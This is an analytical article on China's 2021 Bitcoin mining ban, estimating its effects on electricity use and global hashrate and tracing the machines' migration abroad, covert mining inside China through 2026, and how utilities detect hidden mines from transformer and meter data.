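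The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 669 GWh and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 2,480 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. A variant called synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the other provinces to resemble the mining provinces before the ban, gives a fall of 1,039 GWh with a smaller standard error. As expected, output from fossil-fuel plants also fell, by 953 GWh a month in each mining province, and electricity sent to other provinces rose by 1,679 GWh, although new dams contributed to that rise.

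### From gigawatt-hours to gigawatts

An average month has 730 hours, so the reduction is equivalent to a constant load of

4,679 GWh / 730 hours = 6.4 GW

Comparing this with the lost hashrate requires knowing how efficient the machines were. BeInCrypto reports Cambridge's revised average for 2021 as 63.6 joules per trillion guesses, or 63.6 megawatts per EH/s. At that rate, China's 70.9 EH/s would have drawn 4.5 GW.

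Cambridge's older model gives a higher figure. Its estimates for 1 January 2021, as published by Cambridge Judge Business School, were 137.76 EH/s and 96.48 terawatt-hours a year, or about 80 megawatts per EH/s. At that rate, Chinese mines would have drawn 5.7 GW. Neumueller explains that the old model assumed that every profitable type of machine under five years old supplied an equal amount of hashrate. In a boom year this put far too many old machines in the calculation. The revision lowered the network's estimated consumption for 2021 from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*

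The electricity estimate is about 40% above the better of the two hashrate figures. The gap is well within the estimate's statistical error, which ranges from no reduction to nearly 14 GW. There are also reasons to expect a gap. Bitcoin's hashrate leaves out mines that produced Ether and other currencies, as well as the power used for cooling. The regression compares actual consumption with what it would have been without a ban, so it also counts mines that would otherwise have been built by 2023.

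Mellor cites a larger estimate from the consultancy Rystad Energy, which calculated that Bitcoin mining in China used 86 terawatt-hours in 2020, or 1.1% of the country's electricity demand. This is probably too high, since it nearly equals Cambridge's revised figure for the whole world in 2021.

### Why the provinces do not match the mining map

The national total is plausible, but its distribution across provinces is odd. The table's last column shows how much electricity each province's Bitcoin mines would have used, assuming 70.9 EH/s nationwide, 63.6 megawatts per EH/s and the provincial shares Rauchs reports for 2020. Xinjiang and Sichuan have wide ranges because miners moved machines between them with the seasons.

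| Province | Estimated change after the ban (GWh a month) | Likely use by Bitcoin mines (GWh a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 | Under 1,000, including Yunnan |
| Yunnan | −1,738 | Under 1,000, including Inner Mongolia |
| Xinjiang | −444 | 320 to 1,810 |
| Sichuan | +354 (not significant) | 490 to 2,010 |

Nearly all of the estimated reduction comes from Inner Mongolia and Yunnan, which together hosted at most 30% of Chinese mining. Their mines could hardly have used 4,600 GWh a month, even if the machines were old and many mined other currencies, so something else probably lowered consumption there too. The standard errors for single provinces are between 154 and 231 GWh, but this way of calculating them greatly understates the uncertainty when only one province is treated.

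George and colleagues tested whether stricter COVID-19 lockdowns or changes in economic activity in the mining provinces could explain the drop in electricity use. Controlling for the strictness of lockdowns changes the estimated drop only slightly, from 1,170 to 1,127 GWh. Controlling for the brightness of lights at night, a proxy for economic activity, gives 1,176 GWh.

The other rival explanation is China's energy quotas. On 3 June 2021 the national planning commission gave nine provinces its most serious warning for missing their targets, and officials there may have restricted factories as well as mines. Controlling for these warnings gives an estimated reduction of 1,247 GWh, and including all three controls gives 1,190 GWh.

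The quota test covers nine provinces, including Xinjiang and Yunnan, but not Inner Mongolia, where it matters most. Inner Mongolia had started its own energy-saving campaign in March, and any limits the campaign placed on other heavy industry would be counted as an effect of the mining ban. The electricity data therefore support a reduction of several gigawatts, but they are too imprecise to show what share of Chinese miners stopped.

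### The missing fall in Sichuan

Sichuan was the largest mining province in the rainy season, yet its measured consumption did not fall after the cutoff.

George and colleagues suggest that miners kept operating in secret, using hydropower from small dams off the main grid. But mines that left the grid should have disappeared from official consumption figures, so the total should still have dropped. Covert mining could explain a flat total if the mines stayed on the grid under another description. Alternatively, many mines may never have been in the figures because they had always bought power directly from small hydropower plants, in which case closing them would not have changed the total.

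Lenient enforcement, the other explanation suggested in the study, explains less. Sichuan issued its order four weeks after the committee's statement, and the study tracks consumption for 27 months from May 2021. That delay could hide the effect only if enforcement also stayed weak long afterwards.

New dams are a further complication. According to George and colleagues, two very large hydropower plants, Baihetan (16 GW) and Wudongde (10 GW), began generating in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021. More supply does not by itself raise local consumption, though cheap power might attract new factories. In Sichuan, however, generation rose by about 1,540 GWh a month while exports to other provinces rose by 3,370 GWh, which implies that 1,830 GWh a month less remained for use within the province. That is close to what its mines would have consumed at the height of the rainy season.

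That figure contradicts the consumption data. The same subtraction for Inner Mongolia gives a fall of 2,772 GWh, close to the direct estimate, so the method is not obviously at fault. Both dams are on the border between Sichuan and Yunnan, and statisticians may have counted their output in one province's generation figures and the other's export figures, which would make the subtraction overstate Sichuan's fall. Until someone reconciles the two sets of figures, the flat consumption is poor evidence that Sichuan's mines kept running.

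### How long a shutdown takes

A mine stops as soon as its power is cut, so almost all of the delay is administrative. The listed Sichuan sites were cut off less than two days after the order. The Zhundong order in Xinjiang appears to have taken effect the day it was issued. If the reported 1.9 GW is right, that order removed about 30 EH/s, a sixth of the network's May peak.

How fast a province's mining capacity fell depended on the type of mine. Sichuan closed its large, known sites in a weekend, but a county in neighboring Yunnan was still trying in August to cut off mines with private hydropower.

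Nationwide, hashrate reached its lowest reading 37 days after the committee's statement but only 18 days after the Zhundong order. Industry analysts cited by Mellor estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week of June. If Beijing had ordered power cutoffs everywhere on 21 May, most of the large mines could probably have been offline by the end of the month.

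## Where the banned machines went

By mid-July 2021, China's orders had helped cut Bitcoin's hashrate by nearly half. Owners of the idle machines had to move them, sell them or run them in secret. Eight months after the June shutdowns, the hashrate was higher than it had ever been. Relocated Chinese machines account for only part of that growth, because a rising bitcoin price was also drawing new machines into mining.

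### Why a ban pays miners elsewhere

Because Bitcoin's total payout is fixed, a ban raises the income of every miner it does not reach. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) gives a miner's income as

revenue per unit of hashrate = P × (B + Φ) / H

where P is the price of bitcoin, B the new coins in each block, Φ the average fees and H the total hashrate. By mid-July 2021 the fall in difficulty meant that each surviving machine earned 83% more bitcoin than in May for the same electricity. In The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift*, the president of Greenidge Generation, a New York mining firm with its own power plant, says its revenue "automatically increased" when the Chinese machines went offline.

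*Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) models miners as adding hashrate while they expect a profit and removing it when mining loses money, until revenue just covers costs. Ibañez and colleagues therefore expect hashrate to recover fully after a ban that leaves bitcoin's price unchanged.

That holds exactly only if the new sites are as cheap as the closed ones. If the highest-cost miner still in business after the ban has costs 20% higher than the highest-cost miner before it, revenue per unit of hashrate must also be 20% higher, so total hashrate settles at 1/1.2, or 83%, of its old level. China's power was cheap, so at a constant bitcoin price the recovery would probably have been incomplete. But the price later rose to a record $69,000 in 2021, which made more expensive sites profitable too.

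### The recovery and the new map

Global hashrate regained about 20% over July and August, according to Rauchs. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports 193.64 EH/s on 21 December 2021, seven months after the State Council committee's statement, and a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. Its researchers describe the December figure as almost a full recovery. That is above the 179 EH/s implied by mining difficulty in May, but one-day readings are imprecise, so the network was probably back to roughly its old size by the end of the year.

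The distribution of mining between countries changed faster than the total hashrate. The table shows each country's share of world hashrate in per cent. The third column shows what that share would have been if China's 46% had vanished and no other miner had changed anything.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021, with no change outside China | August 2021, reported | January 2022, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
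| United States | 16.8 | 31.1 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

Most of the increase in the American and Kazakh shares by August therefore came from the fall in the global total. Russia's share rose by less than it would have if Russian miners had carried on as before.

In absolute terms, American hashrate rose from 26.18 EH/s in June to 42.74 in August and 70.97 the following January. Chinese machines took too long to move to account for most of the early rise. Some of it may have been Chinese miners using American proxy servers to hide their location, and some was new equipment. One North American miner told The Information that it would add 100,000 machines in the year to early 2022, enough for about 10 EH/s.

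Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October, before power shortages set in. Russia's hashrate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August to 8.74 EH/s in January, although the country had cheap energy and a border with China. The Cambridge researchers suggest that political risk kept miners away, since Russia's central bank wanted mining outlawed.

### Moving a mine

Mining machines are easy to carry, but finding somewhere to plug them in is harder. Thomas Heller of Compass Mining, quoted by The Business Standard, said owners had to collect machines from sites around China, test, clean and pack them, ship them abroad and get them through customs. He expected none of them to be running again in June or July.

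*Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) describes a warehouse in Shenzhen where workers repaired dirty, rusty machines from rural mines before loading them onto planes. Shaking can damage the machines, and the pandemic had made freight expensive. Bit Digital, a New York company with more than 20,000 machines, began leaving China in late 2020, well before the ban. It still had 9,484 machines in Sichuan on 30 June 2021 and planned to have them all in North America by the end of September.

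Kazakhstan was closer to China than the United States was, and cheaper to reach. Miners could send machines there by truck, and BitFuFu, a large mining company, moved 80,000 this way in containers, according to BuzzFeed News' *For Small Towns Betting On Bitcoin, Mining Companies Are A Flight Risk* (2022). The United States charged a 25% tariff on machines from China, while Kazakhstan's import taxes came to 12% at most. An executive at Bitmain, the largest manufacturer of mining machines, said in The Block's *Why Kazakhstan has become a top destination for Chinese bitcoin miners* (2021) that importers could reduce those taxes to about 3%.

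Many owners looked for hosting, in which a site operator provides space, power and an internet connection for other people's machines, but operators could not meet the demand. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) cites an interview with a sales manager at one of Kazakhstan's main mining companies, who said that dozens of calls a day came from China. Hive Mining, a Kazakh host, had filled all of its 50 megawatts while Chinese miners were asking local operators for 50 to 200 megawatts at a time. Hosting prices there rose from under 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 6. The Russian host BitRiver estimated demand for its sites at up to 2.5 gigawatts, 20 times what its three data centres could supply.

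At first, miners in Kazakhstan were limited less by electricity than by what the Bitmain executive described as a shortage of usable sites. The north had surplus power, but Estecahandy found that the north-south lines were too weak to carry enough of it to the south, and that many lines and transformers dated from the Soviet era. Containers worked in the mild south, but in the north snow could get in and destroy the machines, so miners there needed proper buildings. Bitmain estimated that building each 10 megawatts of capacity cost two to three times as much in Kazakhstan as in China, and at least three times as much in the United States as in China.

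American hosts had similar trouble. Dave Perrill, head of the hosting company Compute North, predicted that many machines would sit in warehouses for six to twelve months while engineers designed and built sites. A new machine cost $10,000 to $13,000 and was expected to last about three years, so six months in storage used up a sixth of its life. Some developers saved time by reusing heavy electrical equipment. Press Herald describes developers converting abandoned aluminium factories and a Chinese miner preparing about 50 shipping containers for an oil field in West Texas. Large mines also needed power contracts. In Denton, Texas, the mining company Core Scientific signed up for 300 megawatts, as much as the whole town used, and the utility made it pay for the grid upgrades.

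Small miners often lacked the money or contacts to move, and many sold their machines instead. Others waited, including a Chinese miner named Tang, who told Michigan Public (2022) in February 2022 that he was still looking for a country to take his machines. He worried that Russia might seize them. He considered the United States safer because its law protects private property, but power and labor cost more there.

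The *Financial Times* counted more than two million machines that 14 large companies had moved out of China within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. But de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that only 2.9 million Bitcoin machines were running worldwide in May 2021, and China's 44% share of hashrate would equal about 1.3 million machines of average power. Either Chinese machines were older and weaker than average, or the newspaper's count includes some that never mined in China.

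Some companies soon had to move again. When shortages forced BitFuFu to cut back in Kazakhstan, it abandoned its machines there and shipped new ones to the United States. Mining equipment wears out in a few years, so where a company sends its next order matters more than what happens to its old machines. Mining also kept shifting within the United States. Georgia had 31% of the country's hashrate at the end of 2021 and Texas 11%, but *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems* attributes roughly half of US mining capacity to Texas, which offers cheap power and light regulation.

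### What the customs data show

George and colleagues looked for evidence of the migration in trade statistics. They compared Chinese exports of mining equipment with exports of similar goods, such as scanners and keyboards, before and after May 2021. They also compared six established mining countries (the United States, Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada, Malaysia and Iran) with other destinations. Exports of mining equipment to the six rose by 30% relative to these comparison groups.

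They attribute the increase mainly to the United States, to which exports grew by $33.8 million a month. But they estimate that exports to the other five mining countries grew by $11.1 million each, or $55.5 million in total. That is more than the American increase, and much more relative to earlier trade (89%, against 15% for the United States). The estimate for the five countries is less precise, but the results hardly support the view that the equipment went mostly to America.

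American import data show a larger jump. Imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to other products in the same industry, or $209 million a month. Only $39 million of the increase came directly from China, though traders may have routed more Chinese machines through other countries. The increase peaked several months after the ban, and George and colleagues think it reflects growing American demand more than the disposal of idle Chinese machines.

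The bitcoin price is a rival explanation. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, found that imports of mining hardware boomed in many countries in 2021, with median growth of 43%. It identifies the prices of cryptocurrencies and mining machines as the main drivers.

The 58% figure does not separate the effect of this boom from that of the ban, because a high bitcoin price raises demand for mining machines but not for the products in the comparison. The 30% figure is more reliable because its method removes the effect of any boom that affected all countries equally. It could still be too high if a rising price attracts more machines to countries that already suit mining, and Komaromi and colleagues found that cheap electricity and a cool climate amplified the boom.

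### How much of the ban leaked away

To estimate leakage, George and colleagues measured electricity use in the five states with the most mining: Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California. After the ban, consumption rose by 416 GWh a month per state, or 2.4%, compared with other states. The increase came from businesses and factories, while household use did not grow. The total for the five states was 2,078 GWh a month, equivalent to a constant load of 2.8 gigawatts.

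They then put Chinese provinces and American states into a single regression. It gives an increase of 419 GWh a month in each of the five states and, by their reading, a fall of 1,692 GWh in each of the four Chinese mining provinces. They calculate leakage as

(419 × 5) / (1,692 × 4) = 2,095 / 6,768 = 31%

The true figure is probably higher, because 1,692 GWh appears to overstate the Chinese reduction. In this regression the number measures the gap between the changes in Chinese and American mining areas, so it includes the American increase. Subtracting 419 leaves a fall of 1,273 GWh per province, close to the 1,170 GWh that the same study found for China alone. The calculation then becomes

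(419 × 5) / (1,273 × 4) = 2,095 / 5,092 = 41%

Both versions cover only China and the United States. George and colleagues had no monthly consumption data for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran. Kazakhstan's grid operator reported that national power demand in the first ten months of 2021 was 1,500 megawatts higher than a year earlier, according to Estecahandy. If relocated mines had caused all of that increase, they would have added about 1,095 GWh a month and raised leakage from 41% to 63%. This is an upper limit, since other electricity use was growing too.

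The American figure may be too high. California contributes 759 GWh a month, more than a third of the total, although George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there. Without California, the other four states average 313 GWh each and leakage drops to 25%. Georgia's figure may be too low. Its mines would have used about 1,000 GWh a month in early 2022 at the average efficiency of 2021, but its estimated increase is only 172 GWh. As in China, the changes in electricity use do not match the mining map well.

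Leakage of 25% to 63% is compatible with a full recovery of hashrate. The leakage estimates compare electricity consumption with what it would have been without the ban, while hashrate returned only to its old level, during a price boom that would otherwise have pushed it higher. Newer machines also made more guesses with the same power, so hashrate could recover without an equal recovery in electricity use.

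### Did the ban make Bitcoin dirtier?

de Vries and colleagues estimate that renewable sources supplied 41.6% of Bitcoin's electricity on average in 2020 but only 25.1% in August 2021. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many had moved to Kazakhstan, which burns hard coal in inefficient plants. By this estimate, emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%.

The calculation assigns each mine the average power mix of its region. George and colleagues instead measured which power plants changed their output. In China, fossil-fuel generation fell after the ban but hydropower did not, which suggests that even mines near dams had increased coal burning by using hydropower that would otherwise have gone to other customers. Fossil-fuel generation rose in the American mining states, especially at old coal plants, but by less than it fell in China. Total emissions from the two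 countries therefore probably fell, but this excludes Kazakhstan, where de Vries and colleagues expected the most harm. An earlier model cited by Ibañez and colleagues predicted that a Chinese ban would lower global emissions by 0.2% or raise them by 4.4%, depending on where miners went.

### When the machines have other uses

Unlike the owners of Bitcoin's ASICs, GPU owners could switch their hardware to other work when Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. No government ordered the change, but it removed the main source of mining income for GPUs in every country at once.

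George and colleagues compared the hashrates of other currencies just before and just after the switch. Those that GPUs can mine, such as Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, had some of the largest daily jumps in their histories. Bitcoin's hashrate, which comes from ASICs, showed no change. The increases, in trillions of guesses per second, were 140 for Ethereum Classic, 35 for Litecoin, 30 for Ergo, 25 for Dogecoin and 15 for Ravencoin. Together they come to 245. Ethereum's own hashrate had been about 830, so

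245 / 830 = 30%

of the lost mining reappeared elsewhere almost at once.

George and colleagues call this a rough approximation, because one guess takes a different amount of work on each currency, so hashrates are not strictly comparable. Including Litecoin and Dogecoin is also questionable, since most of their miners use ASICs built for those coins. Without those two coins, the share is 22%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out GPUs that owners later sold or used outside mining.

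The same study estimates that the switch cut American electricity use by 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatts, which is implausibly high. De Vries and colleagues put Bitcoin's worldwide load at about 13 gigawatts in May 2021 and its share of all cryptocurrency energy use at two-thirds, which leaves about 6.5 gigawatts for all other currencies combined. The redeployment estimate does not depend on this result, because it uses only hashrates.

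The smaller currencies could not support so many new miners, because they too pay out a limited number of coins and each arriving GPU reduced the earnings of the rest. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) found that profitability had fallen by almost a factor of ten, yet at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still running. Some owners were betting on higher prices, some used the heat from their machines, and others carried on out of conviction. Two large companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, expanded their ASIC mining and moved their GPUs to AI and other high-performance computing.

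## Mining that continued inside China after the ban

Mining almost certainly never stopped in China. By October 2025 miners there had about 145 EH/s, twice the country's hashrate just before the ban, although China's share of the world total was much smaller than before. China still ranked third in the latest country estimates, for June 2026, behind the United States and Russia.

### Why the reported zero was wrong

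Cambridge's figures put China's Bitcoin hashrate at 30.47 EH/s in September 2021, or 22.29% of the world total, and at 21.11% in January 2022, or about 40 EH/s. Its previous set of figures had shown zero for China in July and August 2021, and many people took that at face value. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, wrote that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China.

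A real restart of that size would have been very hard, because miners would have had to find 1.9 gigawatts of power in secret within a month. That is what 30.47 EH/s draws at the average efficiency of 2021. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could find or build enough untraceable sites so fast. They suspect that many miners had instead worked through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to proxies inside China as they grew more confident, which made their machines reappear on the map.

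The Cambridge totals support this explanation. The published shares imply that world hashrate rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. China's reported hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s, so the reported total for the rest of the world must have fallen by 14.5 EH/s, even though the network as a whole was recovering. Machines restarting in China would not have lowered other countries' totals, but a change of proxies would have moved hashrate from those totals to China's.

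These numbers give a rough estimate of how much mining survived. In August, China still had between 12% of world hashrate, if only the 14.5 EH/s had been running behind foreign proxies, and 25%, if all 30.5 EH/s had been running. That is 20% to 43% of the 70.9 EH/s China had in May 2021, so the crackdown had stopped 57% to 80% of Chinese mining. The fall in world hashrate after 13 June, from 136 to 85 EH/s, equals 72% of China's May total, which is within that range. The true figure could lie outside it, since some miners may have kept their foreign proxies after September and others may have stopped in June and restarted by August.

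The claim that mining in China fell to zero has nevertheless persisted. A November 2025 Reuters article about the industry's comeback, carried by GulfBase (2025), repeated it.

### How miners stayed in business

Some miners survived by splitting up their operations. One, called Lee in Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*, took less than a month to move his machines out of large mines. In 2022 he had just over 20 of them at five rural locations, with only a few in each house so that their electricity use wouldn't stand out. He said other miners worked inside factories, such as metal-processing plants, and bought power from them. The Cambridge researchers also mention off-grid electricity, which small hydropower plants in Sichuan and Yunnan had sold to miners before the ban.

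Mining pools kept serving miners in China after the ban. A manager at the pool BTC.com told Forkast that the pool did not ask users to identify themselves and that he was happy to see Chinese miners "still flourishing". An official at an overseas mining company said some pools had built encrypted proxies that helped miners get around the ban.

Small operators can hardly account for the total, though. At the average machine's output in 2021, 30 EH/s required about 550,000 machines, or more than 27,000 people if each ran as many as Lee. Some larger sites must have survived too, and it is hard to run a large mine without local officials noticing. Lee expected the outcome to depend on *guanxi*, trading favors through personal connections, because many local governments had earned money from mines. In March 2022 China's anti-corruption watchdog warned that some public servants were using state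 resources to mine. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, also attributes surviving mines to favoritism towards people close to the Communist Party. Nobody has measured how common such protection was.

By 2025 the industry's attention had turned to Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* reports that suppliers described large batches of machines going there, although no public data show where in China the hashrate is. A private miner named Wang, who started there in late 2024, told Reuters that much of the region's energy could not be transmitted elsewhere and that new mines were under construction. A source at a machine manufacturer said cash-strapped local governments had overinvested in data centres, leaving a glut of electricity and computing capacity.

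This surplus probably weakened enforcement. Officials closed mines in 2021 under pressure to meet energy targets, but a local government with unsold power and half-empty data centres has a reason to let them run, especially when a high bitcoin price makes miners willing to pay. Bitcoin reached a record of about $126,000 in October 2025.

### How large the comeback was

The figure of 145 EH/s comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) by Hashrate Index, which belongs to the American mining-services company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the estimates as combining pool data with evidence from the trade in mining machines and the use of firmware, the software that controls them. Cambridge used only pool data, so part of the apparent decline from 21% to 14% may come from the change of method. CryptoQuant, another analytics firm, told Reuters that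 China had 15% to 20% of world capacity in late 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the most recent estimate.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 44% | 70.9 | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% (reported) | 0 (reported) | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 | Cambridge |
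| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
| April 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

Electricity use grew much less than hashrate because machines became more efficient. Covert miners would have drawn about 2.5 gigawatts in January 2022. At the average efficiency of June 2024, 145 EH/s would draw 4.1 gigawatts. If efficiency kept improving at 24% a year, the load in October 2025 would have been 2.8 gigawatts. The equivalent figure before the ban was 4.5 gigawatts, so by this estimate Chinese mining had returned to between 60% and 90% of its old electricity use. Miners with very cheap power can afford to run older machines, which would put the true figure near the top of that range or above.

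Mining machines last about three years, so after the ban Chinese miners must have bought most of the machines they were running in 2025. Manufacturers' sales in China are therefore a way to check whether mining continued without relying on internet addresses. Canaan, the second-largest manufacturer, made 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Reuters. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025.

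Canaan's accounts show a less steady rise. The table gives its revenue from China, calculated from figures in Stock Analysis' *Canaan Inc. (CAN)*. That page is missing its label for China and has the 2023 and 2025 columns switched, but the company's annual totals and the Reuters percentages identify the right numbers.

| Year | Revenue from China ($ million) | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|
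| 2022 | 18.3 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 115.5 | 55% |
| 2024 | 68.2 | 25% |
| 2025 | 169.4 | 32% |

The 2024 share is lower than Reuters's figure because Reuters seems to have left out the bitcoin that Canaan mines for itself. Canaan earned $28.7 million from its own mining in the first nine months of 2024, and Canaan (2025) reports another $15.3 million for the last quarter. Excluding that $44 million from revenue raises China's share to 30.3%. The 2022 figure of 2.8% includes all revenue, so the two percentages Reuters compared are not quite comparable. The comparison also skips 2023, when Canaan's Chinese sales had already recovered, two years before the comeback made international news.

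In late 2024, Canaan's machines sold for roughly $8 million per EH/s. At that price, its Chinese customers would have bought about 21 EH/s of machines in 2025, about one-seventh of the 145 EH/s estimated for the country.

These sales show that Chinese buyers returned, but they do not show where the buyers used the machines. Meta-Luban, a company that repairs and sells mining machines, told Forkast in 2022 that about 80% of its clients were Chinese and that most of them wanted to mine abroad. Canaan gave three reasons for its growth in China: American tariffs that disrupted its US sales, a higher bitcoin price and a subtle change in China's attitude to digital assets. Canaan's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, warns that China's mining rules could affect its customers and so reduce demand, which suggests that the company thinks some of them mine in China.

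### The Xinjiang shutdown of December 2025

On 13 December 2025 Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, posted on X that mines in Xinjiang were facing new scrutiny. He soon added that world hashrate had dropped by about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Harper reported that several industry sources had confirmed the news, and that one of them had given the same figure of 100 EH/s. If that figure is correct, the drop was more than two-thirds of China's estimated hashrate.

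A one-day fall of 8% is within ordinary random error. The seven-day average, which was more informative, fell from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s in three days. That is about twice the change that chance would typically produce, so some machines probably had stopped.

The claimed numbers are also hard to reconcile. Harper estimated that 400,000 machines would draw 1.3 gigawatts, based on the Antminer S19, an older model. To produce 100 EH/s with that much power, the machines would have to use no more than 13 joules per trillion guesses, but even those that Philpot classes as modern use 14 to 17. At the average efficiency of mid-2024, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 46 EH/s.

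Many of the machines that stopped were outside China. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* compared the hashrate each pool reported. Foundry and Luxor, which mainly serve North America, had lost about 200 EH/s between them while a cold snap was leading American miners to cut their power use. Pools with Chinese origins had lost around 100 EH/s, but they also have customers in Russia, the United States and elsewhere.

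By 17 December the pools' combined hashrate was about 20 EH/s lower than before the drop. A day later one large pool, SpiderPool, was still down by roughly that amount, while the others had fully or almost fully recovered. TheEnergyMag concluded that the lasting loss in Xinjiang was in the low tens of exahashes. Hashrate Index later lowered its estimate for China from 145 to 125 EH/s, which is consistent with that conclusion, though the estimate may have drawn on some of the same pool data. Philpot still repeated the claim of 400,000 machines in the January edition of Hashrate Index's update. A loss of 20 EH/s across that many machines would be 50 trillion guesses per second each, less than a quarter of what a modern machine makes.

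The estimate of 20 EH/s measures the hashrate that stayed off, and more may have stopped for a few days. Harper's sources said many miners had switched off voluntarily when inspections began, and these miners could have restarted once the inspectors left. Bitcoin data may also miss part of the effect. Litecoin's hashrate, which comes from different machines, fell by about 20% on the same Monday and had not recovered by the end of the week.

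China's hashrate fell by a further 8% from January to June 2026. Philpot attributes the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the world total fell by 12% over the same period because of low bitcoin prices. China's share rose slightly, so the figures show little sign of enforcement.

### Failure or tolerance

Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, told Reuters that the government "simply cannot stop such activities completely". Evidence from the summer of 2021 partly supports his claim. If the estimate from the Cambridge totals is right, at least a fifth of Chinese hashrate survived the most intense phase of the campaign.

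The growth since then is harder to explain by an inability to enforce the ban. Beijing's stated concerns were financial stability and energy use, and the 2021 campaign dealt with much of both by closing the large, open mines. If China had kept its old 44% share, it would have had about 450 EH/s in October 2025 instead of 145, although its share was already falling before the ban. Once mining was smaller and hidden, officials had less to gain from pursuing it. Lee had predicted something similar in 2022, saying that Chinese regulators tend to start with a blanket crackdown and relax parts of it later.

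Events in Xinjiang fit this account. According to TheEnergyMag, the authorities seem to have tolerated remote mines whose operators kept a low profile. Harper's sources said the December inspections followed an investigation of operators who had advertised their sites on TikTok and Rednote, a Chinese social network. This suggests that the government was not determined to eliminate mining.

Reuters pointed to signs of a softer attitude to digital currencies, including Hong Kong's law on stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency) and reports that Beijing was considering stablecoins backed by the yuan, but any relaxation of the mining ban was informal. China kept mining on its list of prohibited investments in April 2025 and reaffirmed the ban in February 2026, so local officials can still close a mine whenever they choose.

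It is uncertain whether officials could close all the mines. They have acted against mines that advertise but have not shown that they can find those that do not, and China has not repeated a campaign as large as that of June 2021. Still, a load of three or four gigawatts would be difficult to hide from a determined search, even if part of it never passes through the public grid. Miners who survived the 2021 campaign probably hid, but much of the later growth probably depended on officials having stopped looking.

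## Finding hidden mines from electricity data

A determined search for hidden mines would begin with the electricity company's records. Utilities in Russia, Iran and Malaysia use several signals in their data to identify suspected mines. None of these signals proves that a site is a mine, because ordinary electricity theft, pumps, cold stores and data centres can produce similar readings.

### The energy balance at a transformer

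Many covert miners steal electricity by bypassing or tampering with the meter. The stolen power never reaches a bill, but it still passes through the transformer that supplies the neighborhood. A utility that meters the transformer can calculate how much is missing:

non-technical loss = energy supplied − total metered use − expected technical loss

Technical loss is the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat. Suppose a village transformer supplies 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a 30-day month, the customers' meters add up to 60,000 kWh, and engineers expect a technical loss of 4,000 kWh. That leaves 36,000 kWh unaccounted for, or an average unmetered load of 50 kilowatts over the month's 720 hours. In a raid in Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia, officials found 20 mining machines with a total capacity of 70 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts each, according to www1.ru (2026).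 The unmetered 50 kilowatts would run about 14 such machines.

Potapova (2026), in *В Кузбассе прикрыли незаконную криптоферму*, reports that engineers in the Siberian region of Kemerovo found a hidden mine in spring 2026 because the load on one transformer substation was far above what the customers' meters showed. Inspectors traced the discrepancy to a sawmill, where the owner had 40 machines drawing about 100 kilowatts through a tampered metering system. The utility put its loss at 1.125 million kWh. If that figure reflects actual use, the machines had been running for about 15 months before they were found.

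The balance is less useful when measured farther from the customer. If the true technical loss in the village were 6% instead of 4%, the error would be 2.8 kilowatts, less than one machine uses. On a substation carrying 10 megawatts, the same error would be 200 kilowatts, enough to hide 57 machines. Utilities therefore need meters on the small transformers near their customers. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga, has begun a pilot project to install them, according to Eng in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. Tenaga also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants to guide inspections.

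Hourly readings show more than a monthly total. Household theft tends to rise and fall with cooking, heating and lighting, while a gap that stays the same at four in the morning suggests machines. But *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) points out that this method requires every customer to have a smart meter with an accurate clock. If one meter's clock is an hour off, its consumption appears in the wrong hour and creates a false gap.

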